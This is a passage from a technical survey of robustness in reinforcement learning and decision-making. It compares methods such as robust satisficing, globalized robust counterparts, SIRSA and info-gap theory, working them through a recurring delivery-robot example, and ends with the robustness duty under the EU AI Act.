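V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

The bound is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσV(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the final stage's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. To see why it holds, take the worst image in T(x) and the worst image in S(x). Both are in T(x), so their features differ by no more than the maximum in the definition. Multiplying by σ and ρ turns this into a limit on the difference in loss, and averaging over images gives the result.

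The simulation lemma requires the distance between two worlds. This bound instead uses a property of the trained network, so designers can try to improve it by making the features less sensitive. But because they don't know T, they can only measure V(h, S), not the variation over T.

Dai and colleagues connect the two with an expansion function, which bounds the variation over T given the variation over S. Suppose the features are a linear function of the image, S allows pixel changes of total size up to ε, and T allows up to 2ε. Doubling the allowed change doubles the variation, so V(h, T) = 2V(h, S). If S(x) instead contains only the original image, V(h, S) is zero for every network, so it gives no information about V(h, T), and no expansion function exists unless something else restricts the features.

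Dai and colleagues proved that a suitable function exists for linear features and several standard pixel attacks, as long as the features can't be vastly more sensitive to some changes than to others. Without that condition, training could make the features insensitive to every change in S but leave them very sensitive to changes outside it. They don't know whether such a function exists for neural networks in general. In 315 saved versions of their networks for each of two training attacks, variation over the larger set stayed below a fixed multiple of variation over the smaller one.

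They then added a penalty on V(h, S) to the usual training. One classifier of small photographs had trained only against L2 attacks. The table gives its accuracy when the attacker could also use another type of attack:

| Attacker's options | Usual training (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.5 | 85.2 |
| L2, as in training | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| The same, or recoloring | 66.5 | 67.3 |
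| L2 at twice the limit | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| The same L2 attack as in training, or warping | 0.8 | 34.4 |

The usual training carried over almost completely to recoloring but not at all to warping. The penalty raised accuracy under warping to 34.4%, although the classifier never trained on a warped image. But it made a similar classifier trained against L∞ attacks slightly worse against L2 attacks, and lowered that classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs by almost ten points.

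Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be loose and may not predict the loss under an unforeseen attack. For the usual classification loss, ρ can be as large as √2. If the features are the network's final scores, σ is 1, and a variation of 3 gives a bound of about 4.2 on the extra loss. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a total loss of only 2.3, so such a bound would be of very little use.

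The theorem also covers only a single prediction. When a disturbance changes a robot's action, the robot moves to a different state, where it may act differently again. Limiting the effect on each action therefore limits the effect on the return only if something also limits how these differences grow over time.

### Why robustness carries over in some cases

The simplest explanation is that different perturbations can have similar effects. Pushing against a cart and adding to its mass both reduce its acceleration, so an agent that can handle one can handle the other. If so, robustness should carry over along a single physical parameter and weaken with distance from the training values. The results of Mankowitz and colleagues support this, at least for the parameters they varied.

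But the explanation is hard to use in advance. In tests by Kang and colleagues, training against L2 attacks improved scores against snow and warping, even though neither looks much like small changes to individual pixels. Losing a command and receiving it late both interrupt a robot's control, but the robots performed much better when commands were lost. KataGo's repeated losses to new ring attacks showed that a trained program may not handle both of two perturbations equally well, even when people can easily see that they share a mechanism.

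If robust training makes a policy smoother, so that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output, it should help a little against many unrelated perturbations and reduce performance somewhat in normal conditions. The penalty on variation and L2 training both had roughly this effect. Smoothness doesn't explain why strong elastic training lowered accuracy against every other type of attack. The bound allows for this, because V(h, S) can fall while the variation over other changes rises. For the same reason, designers can't use the bound to predict whether a particular defense will help.

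Adversaries may also improve training in general. They force an agent to try more actions and can keep it from fitting the simulator too closely. An agent helped in this way should improve even without perturbations, as most of Tessler and colleagues' agents did. In a follow-up test of the blended-action version, they used the adversary only in the learning updates, not while the agent collected experience. Most of the gain remained, which suggests that the updates themselves help. In the version with seized controls, the agent needed the adversary at both stages. With no other source of exploration, it also learned better than the baseline. By contrast, Mankowitz and colleagues' robust agents only matched the ordinary ones in the original environment, so better training in general probably doesn't explain their lead elsewhere.

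The robot and image results disagree partly because the tests differed in difficulty. The encouraging robot tests used a fixed change, such as a longer pole, whereas the discouraging image tests used attacks optimized against the particular classifier. Kang and colleagues found that random fog and snow barely affected classifiers that failed badly when an attacker adjusted the same effects. Gu and colleagues likewise found that, for a simulated four-legged ant, disturbances chosen by a language model did more harm than random ones from the same range. An agent that does well with a few unseen masses may therefore still do much worse with the hardest mass in the same range.

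On these data, robust training will probably help when a physical parameter moves somewhat beyond the values used in training, or when a new disturbance has the same physical effect as a trained one. For other types of disturbance, the results range from large gains to losses like those in Ding and colleagues' tasks, and nobody has found a reliable way to predict which will occur.

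## Methods that aim to protect the agent beyond the set

Nobody can reliably predict which unlisted disturbances an agent will cope with, so several groups have designed methods that aim to protect it outside U. Some methods change the guarantee so that it weakens gradually instead of stopping at the edge of U. Others let the agent learn about its surroundings after deployment, train it on an ever wider range of worlds, or make it stop when something looks unfamiliar. All of them require designers to supply something new, such as a distance measure, a detector or a program that generates worlds.

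### A guarantee that fades with distance

Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, start from the example of a communication network. Building a network that carries an exceptional day's traffic with everyday delays would cost too much, but ignoring that traffic altogether would be unwise. A sensible design keeps delays normal in normal traffic and limits how fast they grow as traffic rises above that level.

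In their method, U is only the normal range of the uncertain quantities ζ, and a wider set Z contains every physically possible value. Written for returns instead of costs, the requirement is

J(π, ζ) ≥ σ − α × dist(ζ, U) for every ζ in Z

Inside U the distance is zero, so σ is an ordinary guaranteed value. Outside U, the return may fall below σ by at most α per unit of distance. The designers choose α, and the program finds the policy with the highest σ. If α is large enough, the requirement outside U has no effect and the problem becomes the usual minimax problem. Ben-Tal and colleagues called this formulation the comprehensive robust counterpart. It is also called the globalized robust counterpart, the name used in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (2020) and in *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic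 Games* (2019), which extends it to games.

The simulation lemma already limits how fast any policy's return can fall with distance. Here the designers decide how fast it may fall, and their decision can change the policy. Suppose the delivery robot's slip probability p normally lies between 0.05 and 0.30, and the chance q of a shut door is normally 0. Let the distance be the amount by which p leaves its range, plus q. If the robot takes the ramp with probability x, its expected return is

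x(10 − 30p) + (1 − x)(3 − 13q)

The lowest return in the normal range is 3 − 2x. Beyond that range, the return falls by 30x per unit of p and by 13(1 − x) per unit of q. The minimax robot never takes the ramp, so its guarantee is 3 and it loses 13 per unit of q. If the designers set α = 10, the robot must take the ramp on at least 3/13 of its trips (about 23%), which lowers its guarantee to 2.54. But when the door is shut half the time and the ramp is as slippery as U allows, its return is −2.46, compared with −3.5 for the minimax robot.

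The designers didn't have to estimate how often the door is shut, but they did have to list the door as something that could vary and choose units for measuring distance. If they had counted a change in q as twice as far as the same change in p, the corridor would lose only 6.5 per unit of distance, and the robot would go back to using only the corridor. The method lets users choose the distance, including one that treats increases and decreases differently, and set separate limits for separate groups of quantities. This helps a team that knows which changes are dangerous, but any other team has to guess, and its guarantee can weaken slowly in the units it chose while the robot's real losses grow quickly.

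Ben-Tal and colleagues also applied the method to controllers for linear systems. The computation grows with the number of time steps, and in 2006 even 100 steps was too many. To achieve stability, they proposed designing a controller for a short period and running it repeatedly. If the controller at least halves any initial deviation in each period, less than a thousandth remains after ten periods. This works for an initial deviation of any size, as long as the system stays linear, its equations don't change and no further disturbances arrive.

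### Fixing a target instead of a radius

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) introduced in *Robust Satisficing*, needs no normal range. The designers name a return τ that would satisfy them under the nominal model P̂, and the program minimizes how quickly the return can fall below τ as the world moves away from P̂. This rate is called the fragility:

κ(π) = the smallest κ ≥ 0 such that J(π, P) ≥ τ − κ × d(P, P̂) for every P

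If the normal range in the previous method shrinks to the single point P̂, the two requirements have the same form. Ben-Tal and colleagues fix the slope and maximize the level, while robust satisficing fixes the level and minimizes the slope.

The delivery robot's nominal model has p = 0.175 and q = 0, and a model's distance from it is the sum of the changes in p and q. The next table shows the policy with the lowest fragility for each of three targets. In each of the last two columns, either p or q changes and the other stays at its nominal value.

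| Target τ | Trips by the ramp | Fragility | Return under the nominal model | Door shut half the time | Slip probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 8.7 | 3.51 | −1.10 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 57% | 17.1 | 4.00 | 1.21 | −1.57 |
| 4.75 | 100% | 30 | 4.75 | 4.75 | −5.00 |

A lower target gives a lower fragility, as expected. But when the door is often shut, the robot with the lowest fragility does worst, because fragility measures the effect of change in the most damaging direction, and the actual change was in a different direction.

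The choice of distance can also make the guarantee empty. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) uses robust satisficing to combine several classifiers and measures distance by KL divergence. As with KL balls, this gives no protection against outcomes to which the reference distribution assigns zero probability, so the paper's analysis assumes that every class has a positive probability.

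Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare satisficing with worst-case training by bounding the extra loss in a shifted world. For ordinary training, the shift adds LD to the bound, where D is the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions and L limits how sharply the loss can respond. Worst-case training over a ball replaces D with the shorter distance from the ball to the deployment distribution. Satisficing keeps D but replaces L with the smaller fragility. If L = 2, the ball's radius is 3 and the fragility is 1, then at D = 5 the shift contributes 10 for ordinary training, 4 for worst-case training and 5 for satisficing. At D = 10 the figures are 20, 14 and 10. Both robust methods also incur a penalty for their caution, which these figures leave out.

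This fits their conclusion that worst-case training is better when designers know how large the shift will be but not its direction. Satisficing can be better when designers know the direction but badly underestimate the size. In an inventory problem where demand rose more than planned, satisficing cost less overall as long as ordering stock in advance was cheap.

### Satisficing in a Markov decision process

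Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, adapted the method to sequential decisions by counting visits. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Visits to a state can't exceed the number that the starting distribution d and the transitions supply. Ruan and colleagues enforce this strictly under the nominal model, and elsewhere they allow a violation that grows with the distance ℓ:

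Σ_a u(s, a) − d(s) − γ Σ_{s′,a} P(s | s′, a) u(s′, a) ≤ k_s × ℓ(P, P̂) for every s and P

The reward from the visits must also be at least the target, so Σ r(s, a)u(s, a) ≥ τ. The program usually minimizes the sum of the k_s.

The numbers k_s therefore limit missing visits rather than directly limiting missing reward. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, with γ = 0.9. In the nominal model it never breaks, so it makes 10 discounted visits to the working state and returns 10. Now suppose the real machine has a 10% chance of breaking for good at every step. The start and the real transitions supply only 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 of those visits, 0.9 too few. The L1 distance between the nominal and real transitions is 0.2, so k = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The actual return falls much further, to 5.26, because each missing visit leads to more missing visits later.

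A limit on the return does follow. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, a missing visit can cost at most r_max/(1 − γ), so

J(π, P) ≥ τ − ℓ(P, P̂) × (k₁ + … + k_S) × r_max/(1 − γ)

For the machine this gives 10 − 0.2 × 4.5 × 10 = 1, which is valid but far below 5.26.

Ruan and colleagues tested their policies on river swim, a small standard problem in which an agent swims against a current toward a large reward. They computed each policy from the true kernel and then ran it under 1,000 altered ones:

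| Method | Setting | Predicted return | Median actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | None | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Satisficing | Target at 90% of the optimum | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Satisficing | Target at 50% of the optimum | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Worst case | Radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Worst case | Radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

They emphasize that satisficing predicts much higher returns than the worst-case method and still usually achieves them. Its predictions are therefore more useful for planning, but the worst-case policies earned slightly more at the median. The methods differ mainly in what they predict: satisficing predicts a target return that the designers set, while the worst-case method predicts a lower bound. In separate tests with kernels estimated from small samples, satisficing did better in most cases, both on average and in the poorer runs.

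### Identifying the world while staying cautious

The methods so far fix the policy before deployment, but an agent that can learn from its first steps may not need a single policy for every possibility. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* with a robot arm that has to put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes every size. The arm can learn how strongly it responds to commands from a few movements, but it can't learn the peg's size without trying a box. It should therefore identify its own strength but allow for a large peg by choosing the farther box.

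Their method, SIRSA, trains several networks to estimate the unknown parameters from recent experience. The average of the estimates becomes the center of a new uncertainty set and their spread becomes its width, so the set changes as the agent acts. The policy receives this set as an input and trains to do well in the worst part of it, such as the worst half, instead of only at the worst point.

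Xie and colleagues measured the lowest return among 50 environments sampled from each new test set:

| Method | Peg insertion | Running cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious training over the whole range (EPOpt) | 43.2 | 2,272 |
| Cautious policy that receives the set, no identification | 70.6 | 3,806 |
| Identification without caution | 73.7 | 3,774 |
| Both (SIRSA) | 83.4 | 4,146 |

The combination performed best on both tasks, but on the cheetah its lead over the second and third methods is small compared with the variation between training runs. Its large lead over EPOpt shows how much performance an agent can lose by preparing for everything at once.

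In another test, they placed the true environment's parameters outside the agent's set, at 1.25 to 2 times the set's width from its center. SIRSA's performance declined more slowly than that of the cautious methods without identification. Identification without caution also declined more slowly than those methods, which suggests that the protection outside the initial set came from identifying the environment.

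This protects against a wrong initial set, but the protection depends on what the networks learned to identify. During training, they had access to the true parameters of every environment. They can detect that a robot is heavier than the initial set allowed, but a network that estimates only mass and friction has no output that could represent a shut door.

The agent also has to get the information before it suffers serious harm. Suppose the delivery robot starts with the corridor and switches permanently to the ramp the first time it finds the door shut. If the door is shut half the time and the ramp has its nominal slip probability of 0.175, the robot averages one good corridor trip and one bad one. Over 100 trips it earns about 4.59 per trip, compared with −3.5 if it never switches. If the first shut door destroyed the robot, it could not use what it had learned.

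### Adding caution at run time

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds the adversary during operation, without changing the trained agent. Before each action, the program uses a learned model of the world to simulate possible plans from the current state. At every simulated step, it shifts the predicted next state a short distance in the direction that most reduces its estimated value. The agent then takes the first action of the plan that does best under these shifts. Designers can choose the radius of the shifts after training.

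The method reduced how much performance dropped when the researchers changed a hopping robot's mass and friction, or a robot arm's damping and gear ratio. On the arm, planning without the adversary already produced much of the gain. On the hopper, performance improved as the radius grew, stayed good between 0.045 and 0.075, and was lower at 0.12.

The method has no formal guarantee, even inside the chosen radius. The simulated adversary looks for states that are bad for an agent in the undisturbed environment, because only the ordinary value function is available. A state that is harmless there may be dangerous if the disturbances continue. This hardly matters for a hopper about to fall, because a fall ends the run in either case.

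Planning also takes time. Each decision for the hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics chip. Those times are for plans of 20 steps, although the settings listed for the experiments use 40. The simulator pauses during planning, but a real hopper would keep falling. The arm needed only 0.014 to 0.024 seconds per decision, which is fast enough for many machines.

### Generating ever more worlds

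Designers who can't list every environment in advance can write a program that keeps generating new ones. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes several such systems. One of them, MAESTRO, trains an agent for two-player games and keeps a population of past opponents. For each opponent, it stores the environments with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between what the agent achieved and what it could have achieved. It then trains the agent on the opponent-environment pair with the highest estimated regret. Choosing the opponent and environment separately can miss the hardest pair, since an opponent may be hard to beat only in certain environments.

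As training went on, the mazes in a laser-tag game gained more walls and the tracks in a racing game gained more sharp turns, though no one had scheduled the increase. Samvelyan tested the agents on laser-tag levels designed by people and on copies of Formula 1 circuits, all of which were new to the agents. This is a fair test of new arrangements, but every circuit is still a track with bends, which is what the generator produces.

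MiniHack, a tool from the same thesis for building game levels, illustrates this limit. A few lines of code can draw two rivers of lava, water or ice, add two random monsters and turn 5% of the floor into trees. This code can produce a huge number of levels, and an agent that masters them has probably learned something general about crossing rivers. But the program can make a river of ice only because its language has a symbol for ice, and running it longer produces more levels from the same space without adding new symbols.

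Methods based on regret can also miss failures. Samvelyan's MADRID searches for situations in which a trained football program does badly. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, modifies situations in each cell and keeps those with the highest regret. It found weaknesses in TiZero, a strong football program, including a failure involving the offside rule. MADRID estimates regret by comparing TiZero with other policies in the same situation, so it misses mistakes that all of them make. Such a search can still find failures before deployment with little effort, and KataGo's history suggests that there are often some to find.

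### Stopping when something looks unfamiliar

An agent doesn't need to know how to handle every situation if it can recognize the unfamiliar ones and do something safe. Suppose a camera lets the delivery robot detect a shut door 90% of the time before it enters the corridor, and the robot then turns back for a return of 0. Suppose the camera also raises a false alarm on 5% of trips when the door is open. With the door shut half the time, the robot's average return is

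0.5 × 0.95 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−10) = 0.925

instead of −3.5. When the door is always open, the false alarms lower the return only from 3 to 2.85. That is a good exchange, but the 90% comes from tests with this door, and the camera may miss a glass one.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence that detection can matter in practice. The method trains several models of the world and compares their predictions. When two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the program cuts the simulated plan short and relies on the agent's learned estimate of what follows. With this check, the robot arm coped better with altered physics than the original agent did. Without it, the arm did worse than the original agent. The check prevented the added planning from exploiting errors that the planning itself made relevant, so the result doesn't show how well it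 would detect an unfamiliar world.

Disagreement between models is a reasonable warning sign, but models trained on the same recordings can agree and all be wrong. If every recording shows an open door, they may all confidently predict an open door. An alarm based on KataGo's estimate of its winning chances would often have come too late to stop the ring attack.

The fallback also has to be safe in the unfamiliar situation. A delivery robot can usually stop, though stopping in front of a fire exit would be unsafe. A hopping robot in mid-air has no equivalent fallback, so even a perfect detector would not prevent a fall.

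### When moving the boundary is worth it

All of these methods change which cases the guarantee covers, but none can make it cover every case. Suppose a robot must press one of two identical switches. In one world the left switch opens a gate and the right one destroys the robot, and in the other world they are reversed. The robot can't tell which world it is in before it presses. If it presses the left switch with probability x, it survives with probability x in the first world and 1 − x in the second, so in one of them its chance of survival is at most one half. No distance, training program or detector changes this, because the robot has no information that would help it choose better.

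Most deployments are different, because doors, slopes and heavy loads usually leave signs and many failures are minor enough to learn from. A robot needs a hedge beforehand if it gets only one attempt, but over thousands of trips it has time to identify its surroundings. The hedge with α = 10 lowers the delivery robot's guaranteed value by 0.46. On the most slippery ramp in U, it raises the return only if the door is shut more than about 15% of the time, but on a ramp with the nominal slip probability it raises the return even when the door is always open.

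Moving the boundary is also worthwhile when it replaces an assumption nobody can check with one the team can test. The original guarantee held only if the door was never shut, which no number of uneventful trips could prove. The new guarantee depends on the camera recognizing shut doors, and the team can shut some doors and measure how often the camera recognizes them.

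## What can be claimed about unforeseen situations

By shutting some doors and watching the camera, a team learns how well its robot recognizes shut doors. The manager of the building will also want to know how the robot copes with things nobody has thought of. A team with a minimax policy may be tempted to answer with this argument:

1. The policy is minimax over U.
2. U contains the hardest cases.
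3. Situations outside U are no harder than those in U, or resemble them.
4. Therefore the policy is robust to unforeseen situations.

### From listed cases to unlisted ones

Whether a trained policy is minimax depends on whether the computation solved the minimax problem. KataGo's losses show that an agent can beat every human and still be far from minimax. But suppose the team has solved its problem exactly, as it could with two routes and a few probabilities.

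A case is hard only for a particular policy, so the claim about the hardest cases is less clear than it looks. The most slippery ramp in U doesn't harm the minimax robot, because the robot takes the corridor. The shut door does harm it, but isn't in U. If designers collect hard cases by watching earlier policies fail, they get a list of what was hard for those policies.

The claim that unlisted situations are no harder can also be circular. If "no harder" means that the policy still earns at least v_U, the team has assumed its conclusion. Petrik and Russell's condition on next states avoids this circularity, but checking it requires knowing something about the true kernel.

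The best defense of this claim doesn't require anyone to predict the surprises. It treats past surprises as a sample of future ones. Suppose the team logs every event that its model left out, and none of the first 300 caused any harm. If 1% of such events were harmful, the chance of 300 harmless ones in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of surprises are harmful. People judge experienced drivers in much the same way. Some robustness should also carry over to unforeseen disturbances, because different disturbances can have the same effect on a machine, as pushing a cart and loading it do.

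This is a good argument when future surprises come from the same source as past ones and occur independently. It fails if the robot moves to another building or if an opponent chooses the surprise. KataGo had an excellent record against strong players, but none of them had looked for a ring attack. The log also omits events nobody noticed, and a harmful 1% could include a surprise that destroys the robot.

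Even where the argument works, it does not depend on the minimax calculation. The same log would support the same conclusion about an ordinary policy, and the argument cannot be applied to a newly trained minimax policy because it has no log.

### Four kinds of not knowing

"Unforeseen" can refer to different gaps in what designers know. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes risk, ambiguity and misspecification. Its theory doesn't address a fourth kind, unawareness.

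| Kind | What the designers know | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The probabilities | The robot slips on 17.5% of trips |
| Ambiguity | A list of models, one of which is right | The slip probability is a fixed number between 0.05 and 0.30 |
| Misspecification | A list of models, all somewhat wrong | Each slip wets the wheels and makes the next slip likelier, so no fixed number is right |
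| Unawareness | Nothing, because nobody has described the outcome | Any example stops being one once somebody writes it down |

A collapsed floor was an example of unawareness until someone thought of adding it to the list of states.

Data can help with ambiguity. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a radius for a total-variation ball around observed frequencies. With k possible outcomes and n independent observations, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ if its radius is

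r = √[ (k log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n ]

For two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, r is about 0.15 with 100 observations and 0.015 with 10,000. But the team must enter k, the number of possible outcomes, before using the formula. More observations shrink the ball, but they show that k was too small only if they include the missing outcome.

### What decision theory covers

With known probabilities, the standard advice is to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. For ambiguity, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave an axiomatic basis to a rule that scores each policy by its worst expected utility over a set of models:

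V(π) = min over P in U of J(π, P)

This rule is called maxmin expected utility. If we read rewards as utilities, it is the objective of the robust Markov decision process.

Hansen and Sargent were concerned with misspecification. They start from a single model P̂ and let nature choose any other model P, but at a price that rises with its distance from P̂:

V(π) = min over P of { J(π, P) + λ KL(P ‖ P̂) }

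A small λ makes departures cheap for nature, so it represents a greater fear that P̂ is wrong.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues combine the two rules. Their decision maker has a set U of "structured" models, which have some scientific or practical motivation, and worries that none of them is correct. Nature may therefore choose an "unstructured" model outside U and pay for its distance from the nearest structured one:

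V(π) = min over P of { J(π, P) + min over P′ in U of c(P, P′) }

The justification for this formula has two steps. The first considers a person who prefers one option to another only if it scores at least as well for every structured model, after allowing for misspecification. This leaves many pairs of options unranked. In the second step, the person has to choose anyway and uses caution to settle the unranked cases. The formula describes the resulting choices.

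If c is infinite for every model outside U, the formula reduces to maxmin expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call such a decision maker "misspecification neutral" because the possibility that every model in U is wrong doesn't affect the decision. A minimax agent with a fixed U behaves this way.

The delivery robot example shows the effect of the extra caution. Here c is λ times the KL divergence, and the slip probability stays between 0.05 and 0.30. The table gives each route's score, first with shut doors ruled out and then with a 1% chance of a shut door in every structured model.

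| λ | Ramp | Corridor, shut door ruled out | Corridor, 1% chance of a shut door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain minimax) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.87 |
| 30 | −2.47 | 3.00 | 2.84 |
| 3 | −16.39 | 3.00 | 1.32 |

Each score also gives a guarantee that weakens as the model P gets further from the nominal model. V is the minimum of return plus penalty over all models, so J(π, P) is at least V minus the penalty for P. For λ = 30 and a slip probability of 0.5, the penalty is 2.62, so the ramp's return must be at least −2.47 − 2.62 = −5.09. Its actual return is −5, so the bound is nearly exact.

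The middle column stays at 3 no matter how fearful the designers are, because KL divergence again gives no protection against an outcome that every model rules out. All the paper's divergences have this limit, but it also defines a broader class of statistical distances that need not have it. Designers who have listed the shut door as an outcome can therefore choose a distance that allows for that outcome.

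That isn't possible when the outcome isn't on the list. These theories begin with a fixed set of states and define an option as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Every model, structured or not, divides probability among those same states. Someone who can't describe a state can't say what would result from taking the corridor in that state.

Designers could add a state called "something else", but they would then have to assign it a consequence for each route. If it is equally likely and equally bad on both routes, it lowers both expected returns without changing which is higher. If it is worse in the corridor, the robot may switch to the ramp, but the designers need some reason to think it is worse there, and giving that reason begins to describe the outcome.

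### The dispute over info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is meant for situations in which nobody can say how wrong the best estimate might be. Instead of choosing one uncertainty set, it uses a family of nested sets U(α) that grow around the estimate as α increases. The designers name the lowest return they can accept, r_c, and the robustness of a policy is the largest α for which

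J(π, P) ≥ r_c for every P in U(α)

Suppose the delivery robot's estimate is p = 0.175 and q = 0, and U(α) lets each rise by up to α. The ramp's lowest return is then 4.75 − 30α, and the corridor's is 3 − 13α.

| Lowest acceptable return | Robustness of the ramp | Robustness of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| 0 | 0.158 | 0.231 |

A team that needs a return of 2 should take the ramp, and one that only needs to break even should take the corridor.

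Ben-Haim's books presented info-gap decision theory as radically different from existing theories. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proved that it is a case of the maximin rule Abraham Wald had proposed in 1945. In the proof, the decision maker chooses both the policy and α. For each model in U(α), the payoff is α if the return is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Maximizing the worst-case payoff gives exactly the info-gap answer.

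Sniedovich's more serious objection is that this robustness is local. Once α is large enough for even the most robust policy to fail, nothing farther out affects the ranking. He proved that the ranking stays the same however large the full region of possible values is, as long as the region extends slightly beyond that point.

He illustrated this with an investor who divides one unit of money between two securities and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated values of the securities are 16 and 14, the most robust choice puts 60% in the first, with a robustness of 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, it puts half in each, with a robustness of 14.1. The model allows any pair of values, so each result covers only a small circle around the estimate in an unlimited plane. If the uncertainty is severe, the investor has little reason to trust either estimate.

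A local ranking can also be badly misleading. Suppose policy A works only within 10 units of the estimate, while policy B fails between 5 and 6 units away and works everywhere else. Info-gap gives A a robustness of 10 and B only 5. If the true value can be up to 1,000 units away in either direction, A fails on 99% of the range and B on 0.1%. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), on Sniedovich's website, gives a similar example.

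Ben-Haim (2010) answered such objections in a list of frequently asked questions. He argued that an info-gap model isn't local and has no known worst case, because its sets usually expand without limit. He added that the estimate influences the decision, but the method doesn't assume the estimate is right. It measures how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable.

He also argued that maximin and info-gap can lead to different choices. Suppose the delivery robot's team believes that p and q may each rise by up to 0.2. The ramp's worst return is then −1.25 and the corridor's is 0.4, so the maximin choice is the corridor. If the team needs a return of 2, neither route is guaranteed to provide it, and the info-gap choice is the ramp because the ramp meets the requirement over a wider range of increases in p and q. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe the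 info-gap choice as maximin by assuming a suitable limit on the uncertainty. But a team that believes the limit is 0.2 can't change that belief just to get a more acceptable answer.

Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right about the mathematics, but they use different maximin problems. Sniedovich's maximizes the size of the uncertainty set, while the one Ben-Haim compares with info-gap maximizes the worst-case return over a fixed set. Sniedovich has the better case on locality, because the robustness score uses the family of sets only up to the first failure, even if the family is unlimited.

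That score is still useful when the estimate is fairly good and moderate errors are more likely than large ones. Ben-Haim cites theorems showing that, under certain conditions, the more robust choice is also more likely to succeed. A team would have to show that its own problem meets those conditions. The choice of metric is also likely to affect the outcome, as Sprenger notes in a passage quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011).

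Ben-Haim says that info-gap analysis can help people explore how their options relate to what they don't know, including "unknown unknowns", but that the final decision takes value judgments. The analysis itself varies quantities that someone has named, so the corridor's robustness of 0.077 allows for a shut door only because q is in the model.

### Wording a claim that someone can check

Nobody can test the claim that "the robot is robust to unforeseen conditions", because it gives no conditions to test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and under which disturbances ("robustness to what").

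Consider two medical image classifiers that use convolutional networks to detect disease, one in tissue slides from kidney tumors and the other in chest X-rays. One team tested the kidney classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack. Another trained the X-ray classifier on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Each team could call its classifier robust, but neither test provides evidence about the problem the other team studied.

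For an agent with a worst-case guarantee, a checkable claim also has to include the evidence that the real environment is in U, and how the team found the worst case. Suppose the delivery robot's designers let the door be shut on up to 16% of trips, so that the minimax robot takes the ramp. Their claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Promise | An average return of at least 1 per trip |
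| Set | Slip probability from 0.05 to 0.30; door shut on up to 16% of trips; everything else as modeled |
| Evidence for membership | 70 slips in 400 crossings of this ramp from March to May, which puts the slip probability in those months at roughly 0.14 to 0.21 |
| Solution method | Exact calculation of the worst case for both routes and every mixture |
| Running policy | The installed software made all 400 crossings |
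| Tests outside the set | With oil on the ramp, 48 slips in 100 crossings and an average return of −4.4 |
| When the claim lapses | New flooring, new wheels, or more than 30 slips in any 100 crossings |

Someone who doubts this claim can dispute a particular line. For instance, they might object that the ramp could be more slippery in winter than it was in spring, and the team could respond by repeating the crossings in January. The team doesn't need evidence about the door because this policy never uses the corridor, but it would need a lot if the robot went that way.

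The oil test adds to what people know about the robot but doesn't extend the guarantee. Such tests are more informative if someone who hasn't seen U chooses them, since the designers tend to think of disturbances they have already modeled. The team should report how it chose the tests, and the failures as well as the successes.

The guarantee also covers only the average result, which doesn't show how bad a single failure is. Simeone measures this with the conditional value-at-risk, the average result over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. The ramp robot's worst 10% of trips average −20, even at the slip probability seen in spring. A manager who can't tolerate any falls needs that number more than the guaranteed average.

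### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to be robust. Under *Article 15*, they must achieve "an appropriate level" of robustness and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

The duty doesn't apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains the postponement, which took effect on July 27, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the duty will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and law enforcement. It will apply to systems under Annex I from August 2, 2028.

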